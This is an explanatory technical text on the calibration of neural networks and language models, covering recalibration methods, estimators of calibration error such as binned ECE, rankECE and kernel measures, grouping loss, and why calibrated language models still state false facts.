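Differences in the generalization gap, which is how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data, may explain why studies of neural networks' calibration reached different results. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found the networks well calibrated in 2005, Guo and colleagues found them overconfident in 2017, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found several newer designs well calibrated. Carrell and colleagues argue that these results depend more on the gap than on the networks' design. More data, smaller networks and augmentation (training on randomly altered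 copies of the images) all tend to narrow the gap, so they should improve calibration.

The 2021 study attributed some of the improvement to the newer designs, but a newer design alone does not prevent overconfidence. The Vision Transformer trained on 10,000 reused images had one and still became badly overconfident. Carrell and colleagues' explanation is consistent with the earlier results, but they did not repeat those studies to test it on the original networks.

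Nakkiran and colleagues add that whether the match holds depends on when developers stop training. Developers of image classifiers usually watch the error rate on test images and often continue while it falls, even if the test loss is rising. Suppose a network is right on 90% of test images and gives each of its answers a probability of 0.9. Its average cross-entropy is 0.33. After more training, it is right on 92% but gives each answer a probability of 0.999. Its average cross-entropy rises to 0.55 because each wrong answer now incurs a much larger penalty. Developers of language models watch the test loss itself and stop before it rises. Nakkiran and colleagues offer this as the reason all the base language models they tested in 2025 were well calibrated when answering directly.

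Recent results for other models are still mixed. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of recalibration methods, which adjust a trained model's probabilities with a simple function fitted on a held-out pool. They ran 1,791 experiments, each on one model and one dataset, and included the unadjusted model as a competitor. A method's win rate is the share of its competitors it beats, averaged over the experiments.

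| Task | Experiments | Win rate of the unadjusted model | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of data, classical models, two categories | 832 | about 0.5 | about 0.6 |
| Tables of data, recent models, two categories | 314 | below 0.5 | above 0.7 |
| Images, two categories | 13 | below 0.2 | above 0.8 |
| Images, several categories | 20 | below 0.2 | close to 0.95 |

On tabular data, classical models such as decision-tree ensembles had little miscalibration for any method to correct. Image networks nearly always benefited from correction. A win rate does not measure the size of the improvement, and the image networks ranged from LeNet to recent Vision Transformers, so these figures do not show whether newer designs are better calibrated.

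### Three ways to recalibrate

Suppose developers have a large held-out pool with the same label frequencies as the training pool. They could correct the overconfident model of the road images in several ways.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularized, uses a single number, the temperature T. For two categories, the developer converts each probability p into its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the raw score of a network with a sigmoid output. The developer then divides the log-odds by T and converts the result back into a probability with the sigmoid. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out pool. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves it away. With more than two categories, the same T divides all the raw scores. Their order stays the same, so the same category still has the highest probability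 and the model's accuracy does not change.

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an earlier type of classifier, multiplies the log-odds by an adjustable number α, adds a second adjustable number β, and applies the sigmoid. Adding β lets it correct a model whose probabilities are all too high or all too low, which temperature scaling cannot do.

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher original probability never receives a lower adjusted one, so the adjustment need not follow a particular formula. The developer sorts the held-out examples from lowest to highest predicted probability and starts with each example's label, 0 or 1, as its adjusted value. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the developer merges the two into a block and gives every example in the block the average of its labels. Merging continues until no value is higher than the next, and the result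 is a step function that maps old probabilities to new ones.

| Kind | Original output | Held-out frequency | Temperature scaling (T ≈ 2.2) | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.1 |

Isotonic regression is exact here because the model has only three outputs and each has many held-out examples. It is less reliable when examples are scarce. Suppose there are only five, with predicted probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and labels of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third labels are out of order, so the method merges them into a block with the value 0.5. The adjusted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Every future output of 0.7 or more then becomes a probability of 1, based on only two examples.

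### Which methods work

Berta and colleagues rank the methods by how much they reduce the Brier score on test data. A ranking by ECE would reward a method that turned any model into the constant model by replacing every output with the overall frequency of the outcome. Recalibration cannot reduce refinement loss, because it cannot separate cases that the model gave the same probability. So if the Brier score falls, calibration loss must have fallen by more than any increase in refinement loss.

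With two categories, the best methods on average were quadratic scaling (which adds a squared term to Platt scaling), Platt scaling and the closely related beta calibration. Smooth functions generally did better than methods that sort predictions into bins and assign one value to each bin. The binning methods did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. A variant of isotonic regression that replaces the steps with sloping lines also did better than the standard version.

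Scikit-learn's version of Platt scaling made the classical models' predictions worse on average. It works on the probabilities instead of the log-odds, so no choice of α and β leaves a model with many different outputs unchanged, and the method distorts even a perfectly calibrated model. The log-odds version leaves a model unchanged when α = 1 and β = 0.

Fitting more numbers helped only when the fit was suitably constrained. Matrix scaling fits K(K + 1) numbers for K categories, or 10,100 for 100 categories, but it barely improved on temperature scaling, which fits one. Structured matrix scaling fits as many numbers as matrix scaling, with penalties that depend on the size of the pool and the number of categories. It ranked first on average in tasks with several categories. Berta and colleagues developed both structured matrix scaling and quadratic scaling, but they have published the predictions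 and code, so others can check the ranking. They ran every method with fixed settings, and the benchmark contains no language models.

### A new pool to match

Recalibration makes the model match the frequencies in held-out data instead of those in its training data. Suppose the memorizing model is a real network that outputs 0.999 and 0.001 instead of exactly 1 and 0. On a large held-out pool, the best temperature is about 7.2, which changes the outputs to 0.724 and 0.276. The model is then calibrated on new images, and its Brier score on them falls from 0.276 to 0.200.

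The recalibrated model is no longer calibrated on its training images, where it is now badly underconfident. All the training images to which it gives a 0.724 probability of showing a pedestrian do show one, because it has memorized their labels.

The new probabilities also don't reflect the mix of labels within each kind of image. If the memorizing model copies the label "pedestrian" for a new image of kind B, it gives a probability of 0.724, although only 30% of kind B images show a pedestrian. The 0.724 is the share of copied "pedestrian" labels that were right on held-out images, averaged over all three kinds. The by-kind model, which has a Brier score of 0.138, keeps differences between the kinds that no adjustment of the memorizing model's two outputs could recover.

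The held-out pool is finite too, and proven guarantees for recalibration are loose. Fujisawa and Futami's theorem covers, for example, a Laplace kernel with a single numerical input, which could be another model's output. With the theorem's constants set to 1, the middle term is 30/√n, or 0.3 for 10,000 held-out examples. In practice, developers rely on a further set of examples to check whether recalibration has worked.

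### Calibration to a body of text

For a language model, the training pool is a large body of text, and the outcome is the next token. The model is calibrated in this sense if tokens it gives a 70% probability come next 70% of the time in text from the same source. Nakkiran and colleagues say there is strong evidence that base models usually meet this standard.

The standard is what people wrote, which may not be true. If 80% of the passages on some subject repeat a myth, a model calibrated to those passages gives the myth a probability of 0.8. In some theoretical work on hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, the body of text is the only standard. According to *Innovation* (2026), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proposed a framework in 2024 in which a fact is any statement that the source of the documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained on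 Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia.

For multiple-choice questions, the next token can be the whole answer, so if the text usually gives correct answers, confidence that matches the text also nearly matches the truth. For longer answers, Nakkiran and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning to compare confidence with the truth. When base models answered directly, their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy, so a model that answered few questions correctly could be as well calibrated as one that answered many correctly.

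Their explanation requires questions that resemble the model's training text, so they expect different results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The explanation also requires that a model can easily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. To test this, they added a small trainable component to base models of five sizes and trained it to make that prediction for school mathematics problems. The models for which it succeeded were also better calibrated. This is a correlation within one family of models on one dataset, but it supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the calibration results do.

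### Why a calibrated model states false birthdays

A language model can be calibrated and still state many falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as its main example, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Suppose that when someone's birthday comes up, the training text gives a date 90% of the time and "I don't know" the other 10%. For a person whose birthday never appears, a model could match the text by giving "I don't know" a probability of 0.1 and dividing the other 0.9 equally among 365 dates. Each date would have a probability of about 0.0025, which fairly reflects the uncertainty.

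But the model generates text by sampling from these probabilities. Nine times out of ten it states a specific date, which is almost always wrong. The reader sees a confident statement but not the probabilities behind it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Sampling many answers, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, would reveal the model's uncertainty.

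A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then give that answer a probability of 1, while its frequency in the text is 0.1. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem about this conflict. To measure miscalibration, they take all the responses to which the model gives more than a certain small probability. Their measure, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives those responses and their total frequency in the source of the training text. Training tends to make δ small, for much the same reason that it rules out useful relabellings. If δ is not zero, one can lower the cross-entropy by multiplying the probabilities of all those responses by a common factor and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one.

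The theorem concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It sets a lower bound on a model's error rate, equal to the singleton rate minus δ and two corrections. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the whole pool. It comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how often the next observation will be something new. If many birthdays appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all, and the model can only guess those. One correction shrinks as the pool grows, and the other is small when every question has many possible wrong answers. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the corrections total 2 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 18% minus δ.

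This does not make hallucinations inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise answers "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated to ordinary text. A model that perfectly reproduced the source of its training text would be calibrated and, if that text were free of errors, would make none itself, but it would need an impractical amount of data. Errors therefore come from calibration combined with limited data. The theorem also uses a very weak form of calibration, a single comparison at one threshold, which even a model that gives every possible response the same probability passes.

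### What further training does

Developers often train a base model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. This can change the best probability for each answer. Suppose one answer is right with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and the model gives the first answer with probability s and the second otherwise. If each right answer earns one point, the expected reward is 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s), or 0.4 + 0.2s. The reward is highest at s = 1, while cross-entropy is lowest at s = 0.6. Training on the reward alone therefore pushes the model to give the first answer every time, even though it is right only 60% of the time.

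OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this account. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. In 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models, though the models were not always overconfident. When models with further training reasoned step by step, they were overconfident on competition mathematics but underconfident on school problems. The largest models in these tests had about 70 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to the leading commercial systems of 2026.

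Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language models encourage them to guess when unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical one that declines to answer when unsure, and developers who select models by benchmark scores will favour the one that guesses.

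Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is right with probability c, its expected score is c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when c exceeds t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering has a positive expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

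Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated target. Testers could check this by varying the target and counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals, without asking the model for a probability. Someone who asks the model for a birthday can see a refusal, but can't see the probabilities behind a single sampled answer. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether any existing model behaves this way.

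## Why measures of calibration error disagree

The ECE figures for the road models were exact because each model had at most three outputs and the example specified the frequency for each one. For a real network, developers must estimate the calibration error from a finite test set, and the estimate can vary severalfold depending on the method.

### The binned estimate

The usual estimate of ECE uses bins, as a reliability diagram does. If bin b holds n_b of the n test cases, with an average prediction of f̄_b and an observed frequency of ȳ_b, then

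ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |ȳ_b − f̄_b|.

Suppose a model makes predictions for 200 new road images.

| Bin | Images | Average prediction | With a pedestrian | Frequency | Gap | Share of images × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 80 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 40 | 0.30 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
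| 0.8 to 1 | 40 | 0.95 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.06. Many newer measures average the squared gaps instead, which gives 0.0045, or 0.067 after taking the square root.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose half the images in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 receive a prediction of 0.62 and the other half 0.78. Pedestrians appear in 78% of the images with the lower prediction and 62% of those with the higher one. Every prediction is wrong by 0.16, but the average prediction and the overall frequency of pedestrians are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Splitting the bin at 0.7 would reveal an error of 0.16 in each new bin.

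Any fixed set of bins can hide calibration error. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that for any set of bins, and any model whose output is a continuous, one-to-one function of a single input, there is a population on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. With unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true error.

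They also looked for hidden error in practice by recalibrating an image network with Platt scaling and testing it on 25,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the estimated calibration error was about 0.02. With finer bins, the estimate was at least twice as large. But finer bins hold fewer cases each, which can raise the estimate even for a perfectly calibrated model.

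### Apparent error in a calibrated model

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 1,000 cases with predictions close to 0.5, divided into ten bins of 100. Each bin should contain about 50 positive outcomes, with a standard deviation of 5, so the observed frequency has a standard deviation of 0.05 and differs from 0.5 by about 0.04 on average. Because the formula takes absolute values, bins with frequencies that are too high don't offset bins with frequencies that are too low, and the expected ECE is 0.04 even though the model's true error is zero. The expected ECE is 0.12 with 100 bins of ten cases and 0.013 with a single bin.

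The size of this effect also depends on the predictions. If a calibrated model's predictions are all close to 0.99, the observed frequencies vary much less, and ten bins of 100 give an expected ECE of only 0.007. The expected ECEs of two perfectly calibrated models can therefore differ more than fivefold on test sets of the same size.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues recommend comparing the estimated ECE with the values a calibrated model would have produced. The analyst resamples the model's predictions, draws an artificial label for each using its predicted probability, calculates the ECE, and repeats this many times. An ECE of 0.05 would be unremarkable for the model with predictions near 0.5 but strong evidence of miscalibration for the one with predictions near 0.99.

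### A jump in the exact error

Even with unlimited data, the exact ECE can change sharply when a model's predictions barely change. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of image, one that always shows a pedestrian and one that never does. A model that predicts 0.5 for both has an ECE of zero. If it instead predicts 0.501 for the images with a pedestrian and 0.499 for the others, its ECE rises to 0.499, because all of the images given 0.501 show a pedestrian and none of those given 0.499 do.

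The model's Brier score improves slightly, from 0.25 to 0.249. Rounding its outputs to two decimal places would return the ECE to zero. A binned estimate is zero if both outputs fall in the same bin and 0.499 if a bin boundary separates them. The smooth calibration error, which allows only weights that change gradually with the output, rises from zero to 0.0005.

### More than two categories

With several categories, researchers also have to decide which probabilities should match frequencies. There are three common definitions:

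- Top-label calibration: among the cases where the model's highest probability is p, the category with that probability is right a fraction p of the time.
- Classwise calibration: for each category separately, among the cases where the model gives it probability p, it occurs a fraction p of the time.
- Full-vector calibration: among the cases that receive the same list of probabilities q, every category k occurs with frequency q_k.

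Top-label calibration is the weakest of the three definitions. Suppose a model gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.85 in half of all images and 0.15 in the other half, and pedestrians appear in 95% of the first half and 25% of the second. The model's highest probability is always 0.85, and the category it favours is correct in 95% of the first half and 75% of the second, or 85% overall. The model is therefore top-label calibrated, even though it underestimates the probability of a pedestrian in both halves. Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe the three definitions as equivalent when there are only two categories, but this example shows that top-label calibration is weaker even then.

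Their own example has three categories, here labelled as road scenes. Each of its six predictions is equally common.

| Pedestrian: predicted | Pedestrian: observed | Animal: predicted | Animal: observed | None: predicted | None: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
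| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The highest probability is always 0.6, and the favoured category is correct 60% of the time. The model is also classwise calibrated. For instance, in the two rows where it gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.1, pedestrians appear in 20% of the images in one and none in the other, an average of 10%. But in every row, the three probabilities taken together don't match the actual frequencies. When the model predicts 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, as in the first row, pedestrians appear twice as often as predicted.

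Most published ECE figures concern only the top label, partly because the full-vector error is hard to estimate. Few cases share nearly the same list of probabilities. Even if an analyst sorts each probability into just three equal ranges, 1,000 categories allow about half a million possible bins.

### Debiased and ranking-based estimates

Sampling noise inflates squared gaps by a predictable amount. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed frequency. Kumar and colleagues analyse a debiased estimator from meteorology that subtracts an estimate of this variance. For a model with a single output s_b in each bin, it is

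Σ_b (n_b/n) · [(ȳ_b − s_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1)].

In the calibrated example with bins of 100, the expected squared gap and the expected correction are both 0.0025, so the corrected estimate averages zero, although a single estimate can be negative. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed for the corrected estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, while their guarantee for the uncorrected estimate requires a number that grows with the number of bins itself.

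The correction does not account for errors that cancel inside a bin. If the model's outputs are continuous, the formula estimates the error of a coarser model that gives one output per bin. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose deploying the coarser model. Developers fit a smooth recalibration function and then replace all its outputs in each bin with their average. They can measure the calibration error of the resulting model, but it no longer distinguishes between cases in the same bin, which can increase its refinement loss.

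Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, do without bins. They sort the test cases by predicted probability, calculate each residual r_i (the outcome minus the prediction), and multiply neighbouring residuals:

rankECE = (1/n) · (r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + … + r_{n−1}r_n).

If two cases have the same prediction and the true frequency at that prediction is higher than the prediction by g, each residual (outcome minus prediction) averages g. The two outcomes are independent, so the product of the residuals averages g². Squaring a single noisy gap would add the variance of the noise to that average.

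Neighbouring predictions are only nearly equal, so the method assumes that the gap between frequency and prediction does not change too abruptly. The average value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the sum of the gap's rises and falls as the prediction goes from 0 to 1. In one of the paper's examples, the gap alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 over 25 cycles, so the true squared error is 0.04. Using ten bins detects at most 0.016 of this error, however large the sample, while rankECE averages at least 0.037 with 10,000 cases.

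RankECE also provides a test of perfect calibration. For 1,000 predictions near 0.5 from a calibrated model, rankECE varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.008, so a test at the 5% level rejects calibration when rankECE exceeds 0.013. A uniform gap between predictions and frequencies would have to be about 0.11 for rankECE to reach 0.013 on average. Comparing the average prediction with the overall frequency would detect a uniform gap of only 0.03 more often than not. The rankECE test can find errors of almost any shape, but it is less sensitive to simple ones such as a uniform gap.

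Chatterjee and Barber tested the measure on four classifiers that judge whether product reviews are positive, and it approximated the squared error better overall than binned estimates did. Their reference value was itself a debiased binned estimate, calculated from 50,000 reviews, because nobody knows the true error of a real model.

### Kernel-based measures

The joint kernel calibration error compares all pairs of test cases instead of neighbours in a ranking. For each pair, the analyst multiplies the residuals category by category, adds up the products and weights the sum by a kernel, which measures the similarity of the two predictions. The average over all pairs has an expected value of zero if the model is calibrated and, with a suitable kernel, only if it is. The measure handles full prediction vectors without bins, but the analyst has to choose the kernel and how quickly similarity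 falls with distance.

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, object that the joint measure and ECE both depend on how often a model makes each prediction. They describe a model that outputs 0.3 for some inputs and 0.6 for others, when the true probability is always 0.5. If 90% of cases receive 0.3, the ECE is 0.19, and if 90% receive 0.6, it is 0.11. Their conditional kernel calibration error uses regression to estimate how often each outcome occurs given a prediction, and compares those frequencies directly with the prediction. In its simplest form, this error is 0.1 for the example model, regardless of how many cases receive each prediction.

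Whether that is an improvement depends on the question. Someone who wants to compare two models regardless of the mix of inputs may prefer the conditional measure. But a developer who wants to know how far off the predictions are on average in one city's traffic needs a measure that takes that city's mix of inputs into account.

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic also tested how stable the measures are. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, ECE and both kernel measures ranked four models in the same order, from best calibrated to worst. A constant model came first, followed by three image networks, a ResNet, a DenseNet and a LeNet. The constant model gives each of the ten categories a probability of 0.1, so it is calibrated by construction. On random samples of 500 images, the conditional measure reproduced the full ranking in 700 of 1,000 trials, while the joint measure failed to do so in nearly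 half.

### Bounds instead of estimates

Developers may need assurance that the error is below some level, which a single estimate does not give them. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) calculate upper limits that hold with a chosen probability on the exact ECE of a two-category classifier. They use one part of the test data to fit a curve of observed frequency against prediction. On the other part, they average the distance between the predictions and the curve, then add margins for sampling error and for errors in the curve.

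The margins require an assumption, because no method can estimate the exact ECE reliably for every possible model and population. One version assumes a known limit on the sum of all the rises and falls in the true frequency curve. This sum is at most 1 if the true frequency never falls as the prediction rises. It is plausible that a trained classifier meets this condition, but no finite sample can confirm it.

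The other version adds a little random noise to every output to make the frequency curve smooth enough. With noise on a scale of 1/64, the curve's slope cannot exceed 32, whatever the original model. The limit then applies to the noisy model. In three classification tasks, noise of this size barely affected how well the models ranked positive cases above negative ones.

Even so, Ciosek and colleagues need about 10 million labelled cases to bound the error to within 0.01 or 0.02. In their simulations, ordinary binned ECE was about as accurate as the guaranteed methods for three of the four frequency curves. For the fourth, it stayed far from the true value no matter how much data they added.

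Cumulative tests need fewer cases but have a narrower use. The analyst sorts the cases by prediction and keeps a running total of the residuals, which behaves like a random walk if the model is calibrated and drifts if it is not. Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge that these tests detect miscalibration well, but object that the score is hard to interpret and is not designed to compare two miscalibrated models.

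### When the ranking reverses

The choice of bins alone can change which of two models appears better calibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues estimated the full-vector calibration error of a LeNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, first with bins of equal size and then with bins adapted to where the predictions fell. They also estimated the error each network would have shown if it were perfectly calibrated.

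| Network | Equal-sized bins | If calibrated | Adapted bins | If calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| DenseNet | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.007 |

With equal-sized bins, LeNet looks almost four times as miscalibrated as DenseNet, and with adapted bins it looks better. But nearly all of LeNet's error is what a calibrated model would show anyway. LeNet exceeds that baseline by 0.004 with either set of bins, while DenseNet exceeds it by 0.030 and 0.034. Subtracting the baseline is only a rough correction, because noise and real error do not simply add, but it gives the same order both times. This reversal is a problem of estimation. (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic's measures all ranked LeNet last, but they trained their own networks, so the two results may both be right.)

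The ranking of recalibration methods can also depend on which kind of calibration is measured. Kumar and colleagues cite two studies in which temperature scaling gave better top-label calibration than vector scaling but worse classwise calibration. Vector scaling adjusts each category's score separately. The two measures describe different properties of the same predictions, so a larger test set would not make them agree.

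The way a measure combines gaps can also change which model looks better calibrated. Suppose one model is off by 0.05 in every case, and another is off by 0.2 in a fifth of cases and exact in the rest. The second model has the smaller average gap (0.04 against 0.05) but the larger average squared gap (0.008 against 0.0025). *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) takes the measure from the calibration part of a proper loss, but someone still has to choose the loss. With cross-entropy, the calibration part is almost 90 times as large for a prediction of 0.001 when the frequency is 0.01 as for a prediction of 0.5 when the frequency is 0.509, although both gaps are 0.009.

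Some reversals are hard to assign to either cause. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic compared a ResNet with a Vision Transformer on ImageNet. The ResNet was better calibrated by full-vector ECE (0.316 against 0.389), but the Vision Transformer was better by the conditional kernel measure (0.044 against 0.061, both values already multiplied by ten for readability). The joint measure rounded to the same value for both networks, and when they brightened or darkened the images, the network with the better value varied with the setting. They acknowledge that binned ECE cannot be estimated accurately with so many categories. But the conditional measure also gives less weight to how often each prediction occurs, so the two measures might disagree even if both were estimated perfectly.

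Disagreements that come from the number of bins, their boundaries or the size of the test set are about estimation, and more data, simulated labels or a debiased formula can often settle them. Other disagreements depend on how people will use the probabilities, so data cannot settle them. They concern whether to check the top label or the whole vector, whether a few large gaps are worse than many small ones, how much the mix of cases should count, and whether a shift of 0.001 in the predictions should matter. For example, the model that outputs 0.85 and 0.15 has a top-label ECE of zero, but a car that brakes only when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.2 would drive on in the half of scenes where the model outputs 0.15, and a quarter of those scenes contain a pedestrian.

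## Which cases are counted together

Calibration compares a predicted probability with a frequency, and the frequency depends on which cases the analyst counts together. Suppose a model of the road images confuses kinds A and C, which together have 600 images, 380 of them showing a pedestrian. If the model gives all 600 a probability of 0.633, and gives kind B its usual 0.3, it is calibrated on the pooled images. But pedestrians appear in 90% of the kind A images and 10% of the kind C images, so 0.633 is far too low for kind A and far too high for kind C.

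The model's errors on kinds A and C cancel when the two kinds are counted together. For kind A, the model's probabilities add up to about 253 pedestrians, but 360 images show one, a shortfall of about 107. For kind C, the probabilities add up to about 127, but only 20 images show one, an excess of about 107.

High accuracy doesn't rule out such errors either. A model that doesn't distinguish kinds B and C would predict 0.9 for kind A and 0.233 for the other 600 images, 140 of which show a pedestrian. It is calibrated, and its accuracy is 82%, the highest possible using only the kind of each image. Yet a car that brakes whenever the probability exceeds 0.2 would brake for all 200 images of kind C, 180 of which show no pedestrian. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) explain in *Beyond Calibration* that accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold between categories a prediction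 falls, so a prediction can be far from the true probability without reducing accuracy if both are on the same side.

### Grouping loss

The name for this hidden error is grouping loss, a term that Perez-Lebel and colleagues take from a 2015 paper by Meelis Kull and Peter Flach. Write Q for the true probability of the outcome given the input, and C for the frequency of the outcome among all cases with the same prediction f. The expected Brier score then has three parts:

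E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

These are, in order, the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, which even the ideal model would incur. Grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that receive the same prediction. Grouping loss and irreducible loss together make up the refinement loss.

For the model that confuses A and C, two thirds of the images with a prediction of 0.633 have a true probability of 0.9 and one third have 0.1, which gives the true probabilities a variance of 0.142. These images make up 60% of the pool, so the grouping loss is 0.085. The table compares five models on new images, assuming that an image contains no evidence beyond its kind and that the frequencies stay the same.

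| Model | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-kind | 0.138 | 0 | 0 | 0.138 |
| Overconfident | 0.159 | 0.021 | 0 | 0.138 |
| Confuses A and C | 0.223 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.138 |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| Memorizing | 0.276 | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.138 |

The constant model and the one that confuses A and C pass a calibration check that the overconfident model fails, even though their scores are much worse. Recalibration can fully correct the overconfident model, but it can't separate the kind A and kind C images that share a prediction of 0.633.

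### Estimating the loss without the true probabilities

Analysts can estimate calibration loss from predictions and labels alone, but grouping loss depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows for real images, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on it. They collect the cases with nearly the same prediction, divide them into regions according to their other features, and compare how often the outcome occurs in each region. If it occurs in 60% of the cases in one region and 80% in another of the same size, the true probabilities in that group have a variance of at least 0.01. The variance could be higher because this estimate leaves out variation within each region.

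The choice of regions affects how close the bound is to the true variance. Suppose an analyst splits the 600 images with a prediction of 0.633 into one region with 300 images of kind A and 50 of kind C, and another with 100 of kind A and 150 of kind C. Pedestrians appear in 79% of the images in the first region and 42% in the second. The variance between the regions is 0.033, less than a quarter of the true variance of 0.142.

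To find good regions, the researchers fit a decision tree to the labels in half of the data, then measure the frequencies in the other half. If they used the same half for both steps, chance differences between regions that the tree picked up would also appear in the measured frequencies. For neural networks, the tree takes the output of the second-to-last layer as its input, because the categories are easier to separate there than in the raw image.

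The researchers correct the estimate in two ways. First, as with squared calibration gaps, they subtract an estimate of the sampling noise, which adds about 0.008 when a region has 30 cases and a true frequency of 0.5. Second, they correct for binning, which inflates this measure, although it tends to hide calibration error. The inflation occurs because a bin combines cases with different predictions, whose true probabilities would differ even without grouping loss. To remove it, they fit a smooth curve of frequency against prediction and subtract the variance that the curve implies within each bin. In a simulation with known probabilities, the corrected estimate came close to the true grouping loss, while the uncorrected one was much too high.

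### Grouping loss in neural networks

The researchers applied the method to 15 image networks trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 pictures that show 200 of the ImageNet categories as paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration with isotonic regression did not remove it. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny's confidence matched its accuracy overall, but the network was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other. A Vision Transformer with slightly higher accuracy had a lower estimated grouping loss. When the researchers looked at the pictures, the regions seemed to differ in how realistic the images were or in the type of rendition.

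On ordinary ImageNet test images, they found little or no grouping loss. They saw the same contrast in BART, a language model they tested on whether a question belonged to a stated topic. They found evidence of grouping loss for five topics absent from its training for the task, but none for the five it had trained on.

These results suggest that grouping loss is larger when cases differ from the training data. They are weaker evidence that it is small on familiar cases, because a lower bound near zero could also mean that the tree divided the cases poorly. The image tests covered only each network's top-ranked category, since about 50 pictures per category were too few to study the others. All the networks date from 2022 or earlier.

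### From averages to individuals

A model gives every input its true probability only if its calibration loss and grouping loss are both zero. Researchers have defined several standards that are weaker than this ideal but stricter than simply matching averages.

The weakest standard is average agreement, which requires only that the average prediction equal the overall frequency. A model that answered 0.1 for kind A, 0.9 for kind B and 0.5 for kind C would meet it, because its probabilities add up to 500, the number of pedestrians. A thousand labelled cases are enough to check average agreement to within a few percentage points.

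The usual definition of calibration requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies at each predicted value. That model fails this standard, although the model that confuses A and C meets it. This standard is harder to check because few cases share the same prediction.

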